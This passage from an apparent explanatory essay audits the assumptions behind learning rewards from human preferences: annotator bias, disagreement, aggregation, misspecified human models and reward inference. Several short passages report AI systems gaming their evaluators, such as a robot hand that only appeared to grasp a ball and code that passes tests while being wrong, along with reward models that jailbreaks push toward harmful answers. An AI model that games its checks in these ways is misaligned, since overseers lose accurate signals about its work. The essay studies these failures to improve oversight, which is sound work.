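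The untrained assistant gave the unbiased answer 42 percent of the time. Ordinary training on the simulated choices reduced this to 2 percent, and training with the adjusted weights raised it to 68 percent. The improvement depended heavily on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the adjusted training did over 80 percentage points better than ordinary training. For the four it detected little better than chance, the adjusted training made almost no difference.

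The experiment shows that a good judge can protect training from biased labels. It is weaker evidence about human annotators, because the researchers generated the labels themselves and every question had an answer they could treat as correct. They also used some of those answers to correct and tune the judge's scores. On a question about values, the judge's assessment that a choice is biased would be a normative assumption, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism.

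An annotator's condition could also affect their judgements. People rely more on mental shortcuts under time pressure, so the same person might judge differently at the end of a long shift. An audit can't detect this if the dataset omits the time of each judgement.

### What a 70 percent win rate means

Suppose each annotator judges a pair of answers once, and 70 percent choose A over B. Everyone might lean slightly towards A but be unsure, or 70 percent might be certain that A is better and the rest certain that B is. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds that many people might have no preference and choose at random because the form requires a choice.

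| Explanation | Win rate of A | Same person contradicts their first choice when asked again | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A with 70% probability | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A and 60% toss a coin | 70% | 30% | 60% |

These explanations call for different responses. In the first case, the developer can average out the noise and train the assistant to prefer A. In the second, it would be better for the assistant to give different people different answers. In the third, most people don't care, or the question may leave out something they need to know. Saravanan and colleagues prove that one-off forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many annotators take part.

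Two changes to data collection are enough to distinguish the three cases. The first is to have the same people judge some pairs twice. The developer can then subtract the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which two different people disagree, which measures how much of the disagreement is stable. Two different people disagree 42 percent of the time in all three cases, but the differences are 0, 42 and 12 percentage points respectively. The second change is to add a "no preference" button, which reveals who has been choosing at random. In simulations, a method that used only 512 ordinary judgements per question did little better than guessing which response was right. Only the combination of repeated judgements and the extra button reliably distinguished all three cases.

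The repeated judgements have to be independent of each other, apart from the influence of the person's lasting views. Someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it to seem consistent, and a passing whim would then look like a firm conviction. Leaving a week between the two judgements and changing the order of the answers would help.

### Whose preferences the reward combines

When annotators do differ, a single reward model has to combine their preferences, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how it does so in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is. They prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen person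 prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

In their example, a company trains an assistant to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. To put numbers on this, suppose 80 percent of students value an answer that mentions the grants at 0 and an answer that omits them at 1. The remaining 20 percent value the same two answers at 10 and 0. The answer that mentions the grants is worth 2 on average and the one that omits them 0.8, but 80 percent of comparisons favour the omission, so the assistant learns to leave out the grants.

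No better way of fitting the same data could solve this. If the poorer students valued the answer about grants at 2 instead of 10, its average would fall to 0.4 and the other answer would be better. But if each student picks the answer they value more, the comparisons are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. They also prove that the learned ranking is correct if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That condition could hold for a momentary lapse of attention, but it fails for grants.

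*The Sign Estimator* describes this tendency as giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. This isn't always bad, since a developer might not want a small group with extreme views to outweigh everyone else.

A stranger consequence is that the ranking can depend on which answers the developer happened to include. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally common types of people:

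| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average value | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 is the best on average. DPO ranks it first if answer 3 makes up 2 percent of the answers in the dataset and the others are equally common, but ranks answer 1 first if answer 3 makes up 4 percent. Answer 1 does better than answer 2 against answer 3, and the two are close enough that the extra comparisons with answer 3 change which one ranks first. This happens even with unlimited data.

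In another example, one type of reader strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3 percent of comparisons with each of the other two lengths, so DPO ranks them first even though their average value is the lowest.

Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward across types of people, and prove that this is impossible with anonymous comparisons. Knowing which judgements came from the same person, even just two per person, allows an approximate correction. If every type judges every pair of responses, a DPO-like method can find the right policy, but it must discard every pair on which the types disagree. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that response times can also make the average identifiable, under a particular model of how people decide.

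Choices reveal each person's rewards only in units of that person's noise, so averaging rewards across people assumes that one unit is worth the same to everyone. Suppose one person chooses A over B 98 percent of the time and another chooses B over A 73 percent of the time. Their log-odds of choosing A are about 4 and −1, so the average favours A. But the first person might care no more than the second and just judge four times as consistently. Treating their units as equal is a normative assumption, and recording who made each judgement doesn't test it.

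### Detecting hidden context in a real dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in a dataset Anthropic had released. Annotators had marked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers removed the labels that showed which half each comparison came from. They then trained a model that gave each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, and calculated how much of the variation in reward the answers themselves explained.

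The share was 89 percent for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77 percent for the harmlessness comparisons alone, and 53 percent for the two together. A second version of the model gave 63, 53 and 41 percent. The lower share for the combined data in both versions shows that something was missing from that data.

Mixing the two goals made an ordinary reward model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Trained on the combined data, the model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on harmlessness. When the researchers instead scored each answer near the bottom of its range of rewards, the best version preferred the harmful answer 13 percent of the time. That version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent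 for the ordinary model.

This is good evidence that the method can detect a large, known conflict. In another dataset, a low share would show that choices were inconsistent, but not whether the cause was differing values, vague instructions or tired annotators. Different causes can produce the same choices, as in the three explanations of a 70 percent win rate. The method also separates signal from variation partly by assuming a shape for the variation.

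### Finding groups of annotators

Instead of averaging, a developer could try to discover what kinds of annotators there are and how common each kind is. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that this is impossible if each person compares just one pair, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half the annotators like formality and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Every comparison between a more formal and a less formal answer then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about formality.

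Asking people to pick the best of three answers can distinguish annotators with opposing preferences from annotators with none. Suppose the answers have formality 1, 0 and −1, and half the annotators have a reward of 2 per unit of formality while the other half have −2. Under softmax choice, the formal and informal answers each get 44 percent of the choices and the middle one gets 12 percent. If nobody cared about formality, each would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics that extends this result to any mixture of annotator types, with one choice per person. The theorem requires softmax choice, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and that the answers shown vary enough and don't depend on who is judging.

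Collecting many pairs per person would also work, but each person would have to judge at least as many different pairs as the reward has features. Even Mistral 7B, a fairly small language model, provides 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues. Each person would also have to judge each pair many times, because the calculation uses the probability of each choice.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made a single choice. When the choice was between two options, the models predicted the preferences of the two opposite types with 52 and 55 percent accuracy. When it was among three, both figures rose to 58 percent. Models trained on plenty of data, with each person's type known, reached 76 and 77 percent. Even though a third option makes the types identifiable in principle, a method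 may still recover only part of what the data contain.

One person can also have conflicting groups of preferences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) constructs a case in which a model reproduces all of such a person's pairwise choices but selects a rule whose shortfall from the best one is 1/2 − 2ε. The worst possible rule has a shortfall of 1/2 + 2ε, and ε can be arbitrarily small. Testing the model's predictions on held-out comparisons would not reveal this problem.

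### What annotators can see and understand

In an early experiment with human feedback, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved these attempts because they misjudged what the robot had done, not because there was anything wrong with their values.

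Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting evaluators' approval as a response to what they believed they saw. In their model, a person cares about certain features of what the AI system did, and the total value of its behaviour is the sum of each feature's strength times its reward. An evaluator computes the same sum, but with the strengths they believe to be present. If we know that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from their approval that they value grasping.

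The method can fail even when we know exactly what evaluators believe. Suppose an evaluator reviews computer code and assumes that code which passes its tests is correct. Let passing the tests be worth x and being correct be worth y. The evaluator gives 10 to code that passes and 0 to code that fails, so

x + y = 10

The evaluator's scores never separate the two features, so x, the value of code that passes the tests but is wrong, could be 0 or 10. An AI system can produce such code. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover, in combination, everything that can happen. Here it would be enough to show the evaluator one program that passes its tests and tell them it is wrong.

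They assume that the analyst knows the evaluator's beliefs, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They suggest approximating those beliefs with the internal concepts of large language models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this. A simpler check is to give some annotators more time, better tools and the full record of what the AI system did. If their preferences differ from the other annotators', the ordinary labels reflect limited observation as well as values.

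### Total reward or regret

When an AI system acts over many steps, annotators may compare short clips of its behaviour. In the standard model, they judge each clip by its total reward. Bradley Knox and his colleagues proposed instead that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available when later consequences are included.

The two models can predict opposite choices. Suppose Ruth watches two one-step clips of someone acting on her behalf. In one, the person stays at home, and in the other, the person walks to the park. Staying has a reward of 1 and walking 0, so if Ruth judges by total reward, she prefers the clip of staying 73 percent of the time. But walking at once is worth 3 in the long run, while staying for another period before walking is worth 2.5. Walking therefore has a regret of 0 and staying 0.5, so if she judges by regret, she prefers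 the clip of walking 62 percent of the time.

If Ruth judges by regret but the analyst assumes she judges by total reward, the analyst will conclude that walking is worth 0.5 more to her than staying. The error has the form of a shaping potential, so a machine that maximised the inferred reward would walk to the park, as Ruth wants, but would keep walking in circles if the council rerouted the path.

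The two models agree for a single answer to a single prompt because there are no later steps. The choice between them matters more for assistants that carry out long tasks.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) argues that people may also consider how capable they think the AI system is. For example, a road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the AI to make mistakes would prefer the longer road inland.

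They tested this with a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with one faster clip and one more cautious clip. Participants who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

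The result is limited evidence that people's beliefs about the system affect their preferences. Of 259 participants, 113 failed the quality checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Participants also read that their preferences would help improve the car, which encouraged them to think about its abilities. It would be useful to know whether the effect appears when the instructions don't draw attention to those abilities.

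Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations in which an agent had to cross a grid with cliffs. Annotators usually produced better scores when they had accurate beliefs about how often the agent moved at random, but not always. When half of the moves were random, annotators who knew this produced an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for annotators who assumed perfect control. When a tenth were random, annotators who assumed perfect control did better, scoring 3.1 compared with 1.5 for those who knew the true rate.

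### Answers that nobody compared

If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, their comparisons don't determine whether A is better than C. The reward model ranks A and C by generalising from other prompts. If longer and more cautious answers usually won, as in the example about South Africa, the model might give a high reward to an answer far longer and more cautious than any the annotators have seen.

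Reinforcement learning makes this more dangerous because it pushes the assistant toward answers that the reward model has overrated. Raheja and Pochhi describe a typical pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising as the assistant moves away from the starting model, while true quality rises for a while and then falls. The penalty τ limits how far the assistant moves but doesn't show where true quality peaks.

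They also report a theoretical difference between DPO and RLHF. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and is guaranteed to find the best policy only if those comparisons cover every answer that any policy might give. RLHF generates new answers during training, so the comparisons need to cover only the answers the best policy would give. That is easier, but someone still has to compare enough of those answers. Collecting new comparisons of the assistant's latest answers during training helps both methods.

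### Written principles and AI judges

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of training signals. Liu and colleagues' survey also covers AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, for example by testing code. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a form of AI feedback in which a model judged which of two answers better fitted a written principle, such as avoiding harm. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

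Some of the checks are much easier to run on an AI judge. A developer can ask it about the same pair a hundred times, reverse the order of the answers, or offer it a "no preference" option. Horter and colleagues, for example, showed their judge each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. A model can also read a long record that a person would only skim. But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong, and one that has learned from human text may share the annotators' mistakes.

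If 30 percent of people would reject a principle, the AI judge still applies it every time. The labels then hide the disagreement without resolving it, and whoever wrote the principle decides whose preferences count. That decision can at least be inspected, which is an advantage over a Borda count that nobody chose. But principles can conflict, and if the record doesn't show which one the judge applied, the principle becomes hidden context. Combining AI judgements of harmlessness with human judgements of helpfulness can cause the same problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues found in the mixed dataset.

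Verifiable rewards replace the Bradley–Terry model and the annotators on tasks where success can be checked, but they add the assumption that passing the check is what people want. In the code reviewer example, this means assuming that y is zero.

### Whether a useful policy needs the true reward

Developers could reply that they need only the right policy for a helpful assistant, not a theory of human values. This is partly correct. Suppose all annotators share one reward, understand what they are judging, follow the softmax formula with constant noise, and compare enough answers to each prompt. Then the only remaining ambiguity is a constant for each prompt, which cancels, and an overall scale, which τ can absorb. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, this use of the reward tolerates all the ambiguity in the data. Dandekar and colleagues' simulations also offer some support, since the labels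 that produced the best policy didn't always come from annotators with accurate beliefs.

The defence fails when the same comparisons are compatible with different best policies. Giving up on the true reward doesn't help then, because the policy itself may be wrong. Whether the admissions assistant should mention grants depends on how much the poorer students value them, and whether an assistant should personalise its answers depends on which explanation of the 70 percent win rate is true. An assistant trained by the code reviewer may learn to pass tests without writing correct code.

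One could also define success as giving answers that people choose more often. The data identify this target for the answers people compared, but the target depends on which alternatives are in the dataset. This definition also counts the robot hand that only appeared to hold the ball as a success.

Good results in further comparisons cannot show that these assumptions hold. Liu and colleagues point out that developers use paired comparisons both to train models and to evaluate them. If annotators overlook the same errors both times, the trained assistant will win more often while its answers get worse. Independent evidence has to come from what happens after people use the answers, such as whether code fails or students find the money for college.

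### An audit table

The table lists each assumption with a sign that it may be failing and a way to check it. Most of the checks need only a small sample of the data. The checks on bias and on combining people's preferences can show that a problem exists, but someone still has to decide which choices should count and how much.

| Assumption | Symptom of failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Choices depend only on reward gaps and constant noise | Direct comparisons contradict the ranking inferred from indirect ones | Have people compare answers that trade one quality for another, such as brevity for accuracy |
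| Rewards for different prompts are on the same scale | The assistant asks needless questions or prolongs conversations | Have people compare whole conversations, and avoid score thresholds that apply across prompts |
| Annotators share one reward | People disagree with each other much more than with their own earlier choices | Repeat some questions, allow "no preference", offer three answers, and record which judgements came from the same person |
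| The reward combines people's preferences fairly | The ranking changes when the mix of answers in the dataset changes | Refit with different mixes, and examine results for groups with a lot at stake |
| Choices reflect values and not biases | Annotators make the same error repeatedly on questions with known answers | Include such questions, and vary time pressure and the order of the answers |
| Annotators see and understand what matters | Highly rated work later turns out to be faulty | Give some annotators more time, tools and information, and compare their choices |
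| Annotators judge clips by total reward | The learned reward works in training but fails when the environment changes | Use clips for which total reward and regret predict opposite choices |
| Beliefs about the AI system don't affect choices | Preferences shift after annotators see the system fail | Vary what annotators know about its abilities |
| The comparisons cover the answers the assistant will give | The reward model's score rises while fresh human ratings level off or fall | Collect new comparisons of the assistant's latest answers |
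| An AI judge or automatic test can stand in for people | The judge and informed people disagree in the same direction on particular topics | Compare their judgements topic by topic, and follow up work that passed the test |

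## Measuring the damage done by a wrong model of the person

An audit will nearly always find something wrong with a forward model, because no simple formula describes how people choose. The analyst then needs to know how much the error affects the inferred reward. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, better models of people will gradually produce better rewards. But if a small error can reverse the inferred reward, even a model that is nearly right may not be safe to use.

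Skalse and Abate asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) how much of a model's error has to be removed. They gave fuller answers in 2024.

### Errors that do no harm

In Skalse and Abate's framework, f is the planner that the analyst assumes and g is the person's real planner. Someone with the reward R* follows the policy g(R*). The analyst looks for a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under the assumed planner:

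f(R′) = g(R*)

The assumed planner is robust to this error if R′ is equivalent to R* for every R*. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policy or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can reproduce anything the person does, and that the method would work if f were correct.

Skalse and Abate prove that f is robust to g exactly when, whatever the person's reward, they behave as f predicts for someone with an equivalent reward. This lets them list every harmless error for a given model. A wrong σ, for example, is harmless because it only scales all the inferred rewards by the same positive factor.

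| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policy unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational (softmax now, perfect choices later) | Any, if the best action is the likeliest in every state and every action has some chance | A wrong σ |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on variety |

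Inference that assumes an optimal planner is not robust to any error in that assumption. Each pattern of best actions corresponds to one class of equivalent rewards, so any departure from the pattern changes which class is inferred.

If the analyst only wants to find the best policy, assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner seems to do little harm as long as the person chooses the best action most often. A driver could take the back streets out of habit more often than she should, and the analyst would still find her best road if she took that road most often. But many biases break this condition. Alice, for example, prefers the vegetarian café but usually goes into the doughnut shop once she is at the door.

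### How far apart two rewards are

To tell small errors from large ones, the analyst needs a way to measure the distance between rewards. The straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) can be very misleading. Skalse and Abate use a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics.

To calculate the distance between two rewards, the analyst first removes from each whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies, such as shaping potentials. In a one-off choice between three roads, this means subtracting the average, so (2, 1, 0) becomes (1, 0, −1). The analyst then divides each result by its length, which is √2 in this example and gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two rewards in this standard form, and it runs from 0 to 1.

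| Two rewards for the coast road, motorway and back streets | Straight-line distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) | 221 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| (0.02, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.02) | 0.03 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss from following the wrong reward, and that a large distance means some choice of policy would cause a large loss. They measure the loss as a share of the gap between the person's best and worst policies, so the last pair of rewards are as far apart as possible even though the driver can lose only 0.02.

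### Small errors in behaviour

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads and values the coast road 0.01 more than the motorway. With σ = 1, she takes the coast road 50.25 percent of the time. If she valued it 0.01 less than the motorway, she would take it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point in these probabilities is therefore enough to confuse two opposite rewards.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every continuous planner, meaning one in which tiny changes in reward cause only tiny changes in behaviour. Both kinds of softmax planner are continuous. No such planner can guarantee a STARC distance below 1, however small the error in behaviour.

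They acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which may be rare. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because a large shaping potential can make them big enough without affecting any choice. A minimum size after removing the potentials would exclude these examples, but it would mean assuming that the person is never close to indifferent. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, since sending a nearly indifferent driver down the wrong road lowers her reward by only 0.01.

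### A loan and a discount factor

A wrong discount factor can do more damage. Suppose Nina can borrow $95 today if she repays $100 next year. The analyst knows that a dollar is worth 1 to her when she receives or pays it, and wants to find out how she feels about being in debt. Call this feeling x, and add it to her reward for borrowing. With σ = 1, she accepts such offers 62 percent of the time, so borrowing must be worth 0.5 more to her than declining:

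95 − 100β + x = 0.5

Nina's discount factor β is 0.94, which gives x = −0.5, so she dislikes being in debt. An analyst who assumes β = 0.95 gets x = 0.5 and concludes that she enjoys it. The equation multiplies the 0.01 error in β by 100.

The wrong model fits her choices perfectly. It even leads to good advice about this loan, as long as the analyst keeps using 0.95, because the errors in x and β cancel. They don't cancel for a much smaller loan. If Nina can borrow 95 cents and repay a dollar, she will accept 38 percent of the time, while the wrong model predicts 62 percent.

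Skalse and Abate prove that no wrong discount factor is safe in general, however close it is to the right one. If potentials don't affect a planner's behaviour, and the person's actions can lead to different places, the analyst cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. Potentials don't affect the behaviour of any of the three standard planners. The same limit applies to wrong transition probabilities for any planner that responds only to the average reward over the possible next states.

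The proof for discount factors relies on a potential cancelling exactly under only one factor. Under any other, the remainder is the difference between the two factors times the potential, which can be arbitrarily large. In Nina's loan, the $95 now and the $100 next year cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.95 but leave $1 at 0.94.

### When the error stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by measuring the model's error in terms of behaviour. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average gap between the logarithms of the probabilities that the person and the model give to the person's actions. Under certain conditions, the expected error satisfies

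(error in the reward)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

where the model makes its predictions from the true reward.

With unlimited data, the fitted reward explains the data at least as well as the true reward does, but no better than the person's actual choice probabilities would. The true reward fits worse than those probabilities by exactly the divergence, so the fitted reward can improve on it by at most that amount. Under the main condition, strong log-concavity, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the fitted reward. The true reward must therefore be close to the fitted reward if the divergence is small.

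Nina's case satisfies this bound. With her true x of −0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95, the model predicts that she will accept 38 percent of the time instead of 62, a divergence of 0.12. Between the two values of x, c is about 0.235, so the squared error can be at most 1.04, and it is actually 1. The bound is nearly exact, but it still allows the reversal, because a small error in the discount factor caused a large error in predicted behaviour.

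Hong and colleagues also limit how much divergence a wrong discount factor can cause:

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |β − β′| / ((1 − β)(1 − β′))

The largest reward appears in the limit for the same reason that the size of the loan mattered. The limit is very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500, while the divergence between someone who always takes the same action and a model that picks among the five at random is only 1.6.

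Hong and colleagues also construct a worst case for any finite record of continuous actions, such as steering angles. It is a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This person favours precisely the recorded angles slightly more than the model predicts, for instance 12.307 degrees but not 12.308. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely. The construction also depends on a fixed record, and if the same person went on driving, most of the new angles would differ from the recorded ones.

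Their experiments looked at more natural biases. Simulated people crossed an 8-by-4 grid towards a goal, avoiding lava and passing a stopping place worth 1. Their moves went astray 30 percent of the time. Some people underestimated this rate, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. The analyst had to infer only the value of the goal, which was 3. In all three layouts, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the analyst had to infer the position of the landing pad.

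To include real biases, the researchers trained a program to imitate ten people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the assumed model. This is encouraging, but adding more of the program was certain to bring the model closer to the players' behaviour. Real attempts to improve a model could fix one bias and leave another that the first had been offsetting.

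### When irrational behaviour reveals more

The earlier example of the optimist and the dangerous hole comes from *Human irrationality*, which also reports a broader 2021 experiment. The researchers generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The researchers simulated perfectly rational people and people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and random noise. An observer knew exactly how each person planned. It watched up to 30 steps and used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function.

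For seven of the eight kinds of bias, the observer learned more from irrational people than from rational ones at one or more strengths. The exception was a bias based on prospect theory, in which people respond less than proportionally to large gains and losses and may give losses extra weight. Strong optimism was the most informative bias.

The comparison used each bias at its most informative strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. It therefore shows that irrationality can help inference, but not that people's ordinary biases do.

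Using a wrong model of how people plan can make inferences about their rewards less accurate than ignoring their behaviour altogether. This sometimes happened when the observer treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, because it became confident in false rewards. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still worked better than assuming noise. This suggests that an analyst with limited time should find out which biases are present before trying to measure them precisely.

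These experiments are several years old and used small problems. Horter and colleagues drew on both papers in 2026 when they varied the assumed reliability of each comparison used to train an AI assistant.

### Options the person never considered

An analyst can have the right planner and still be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

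The researchers tested such errors in four 20-by-20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among those she had considered, and a robot inferred her reward from a different list of routes. The researchers compared its performance with that of a robot that had the right list. They ran 24 cases for each type of error, and the median loss was zero for every type. The error usually didn't change the robot's beliefs enough to alter what it did.

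Some cases were much worse than the average. These occurred when the person hadn't considered the best route, the robot thought she had, and she had considered routes missing from the robot's list. Her choice could then be the worst on the robot's list according to her true reward, so the robot inferred nearly the opposite of what she wanted.

A realistic bias also did a lot of damage in a fifth grid. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot's list included one more route, which avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. The robot wrongly assumed that she had considered this route too, so it took her crossing the lava as evidence that she had rejected the safe route. This one wrong assumption lowered the reward by 0.67.

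Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either list, and the robot is as likely to mistakenly assume the longer list as the shorter one. Each harmful mistake is then matched by an opposite mistake that helps equally, so the expected loss is zero. But the errors don't cancel for an analyst who always overestimates what people have considered. It is safer to have evidence of what the person saw, such as a record of the pages she opened. If she picks something that wasn't on the analyst's list, the analyst knows the list is wrong.

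### Worst cases and milder experiments

The theorems and the experiments concern different questions. Skalse and Abate can show that a model offers no guarantee by finding just one reward, among all possible rewards, for which it fails. Hong and colleagues tested a few natural biases on a few tasks where the only unknown was a single number within a narrow range. Those tasks could not produce a case like Nina's loan, in which large rewards almost cancel.

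Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true, and that straight-line distance is a poor measure of error. Their own theorem about discount factors relies heavily on many rewards fitting the data. They note that it may not apply if the analyst can restrict the rewards so that no two differ by a potential. Rewards that depend on a single unknown event, such as reaching a goal, meet this requirement. Their theorem about transition probabilities may also not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. These restrictions help only if they are true of the person, and some models remain fragile even then.

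The two papers' distance measures can also give different sizes for the same error. Mistaking a preference of 0.01 for one of −0.01 is a tiny error in straight-line distance but the largest possible error in STARC distance.

So the mild results are good evidence about narrow tasks with a few well-understood unknowns. Decisions about education, saving or health are probably closer to Nina's loan, because large sacrifices now offset large benefits much later. A small error about how people weigh the future could easily reverse an analyst's conclusions about them.

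### Getting the model wrong on purpose

An analyst can test how fragile a conclusion is by fitting the same data under several models of the person. The table shows these fits for Nina. In every row, the fitted model predicts that she will accept the original loan 62 percent of the time.

| Assumed model | Inferred feeling about debt | Predicted acceptance of $47.50 now for $50 next year |
|---|---|---|
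| β = 0.94, σ = 1 | −0.5 | 50% |
| β = 0.95, σ = 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| β = 0.96, σ = 1 | 1.5 | 73% |
| β = 0.94, σ = 2 | 0 | 56% |

The last row shows that a wrong σ can do harm. Skalse and Abate's result allows the whole reward to be scaled up or down, but here the analyst has fixed the value of a dollar, so the error ends up in x.

The next step is to simulate people whose rewards the analyst has chosen. *Human irrationality* explains why real people can't replace them. Nobody can directly observe a real person's reward, and asking her about it means assuming that her answer is free of the biases under study. The simulated people should include some who hold false beliefs, overlook options or are nearly indifferent, and some for whom large benefits and drawbacks almost cancel. The analyst then fits the usual model to their behaviour and counts how often it leads to the wrong conclusion. Reporting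 the average or median error isn't enough. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, the median was zero even for the most dangerous type of error.

Simulations can't show which model describes the real person. To find out, the analyst should fit the models in one environment and predict choices in another. Holding back some of Nina's decisions about the original loan wouldn't help, because all four models fit them equally well, and so would the reward made from the logarithm of her policy. Her decisions about the half-size loan would separate the models. If she accepts it 50 percent of the time, only the first row is right. Distinguishing 50 percent from 62 percent takes a hundred choices or more, so in practice the analyst would have to combine data from many borrowers and assume they are alike.

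The new environment should resemble the one where the reward will be used. Hong and colleagues point out that without knowing that environment, we can't put an upper limit on the loss from a wrong reward, because some environments greatly magnify small errors.

Models outside the table may also pass this test. For example, with β = 0.93, σ = 2 and x = −1, Nina would also accept the two loans 62 and 50 percent of the time. But x is negative for any combination of β and σ that fits both percentages. The analyst can therefore report that Nina dislikes debt under every model of this form that passed, with x equal to −0.5 or −1 depending on how noisy her choices are.

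The report should also say which models the new choices ruled out and which ones the analyst rejected by judgement. As with Tom's present bias, no choice can show whether Nina's impatience is part of what she values or a mistake in her planning. The report should therefore give the two accounts as separate answers and say what each would imply for how a machine should act on her behalf.

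## Acting when several rewards remain possible

Before trying to find out which of two accounts of Nina's impatience is right, it is worth checking whether they would lead a machine acting for her to do different things. If they would, the machine can't follow both. It can choose an act that limits the loss whichever account is right, or it can treat both as possible and ask her.

### Predictions that don't need the reward

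Economists call a prediction about what would happen after some change a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) worked out which counterfactuals the data determine even when the data don't determine the reward. Two rewards that fit the old behaviour predict the same new behaviour if they still differ only by a shaping potential after the change.

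Ruth's walks on the old path fit both her own reward (1 for staying at home, 0 for walking and 3 for the park) and Omar's (1, 3 and 0). If the council starts paying walkers and each payment is worth 1 to her, walking becomes worth 1 under her own reward and 4 under Omar's. Both then predict that she will walk 69 percent of the time, up from 55. If new paving instead doubles what she gets from the walk itself, the value of walking stays at 0 under her own reward, which predicts no change from 55 percent. Under Omar's it rises from 3 to 6, which predicts 87 percent.

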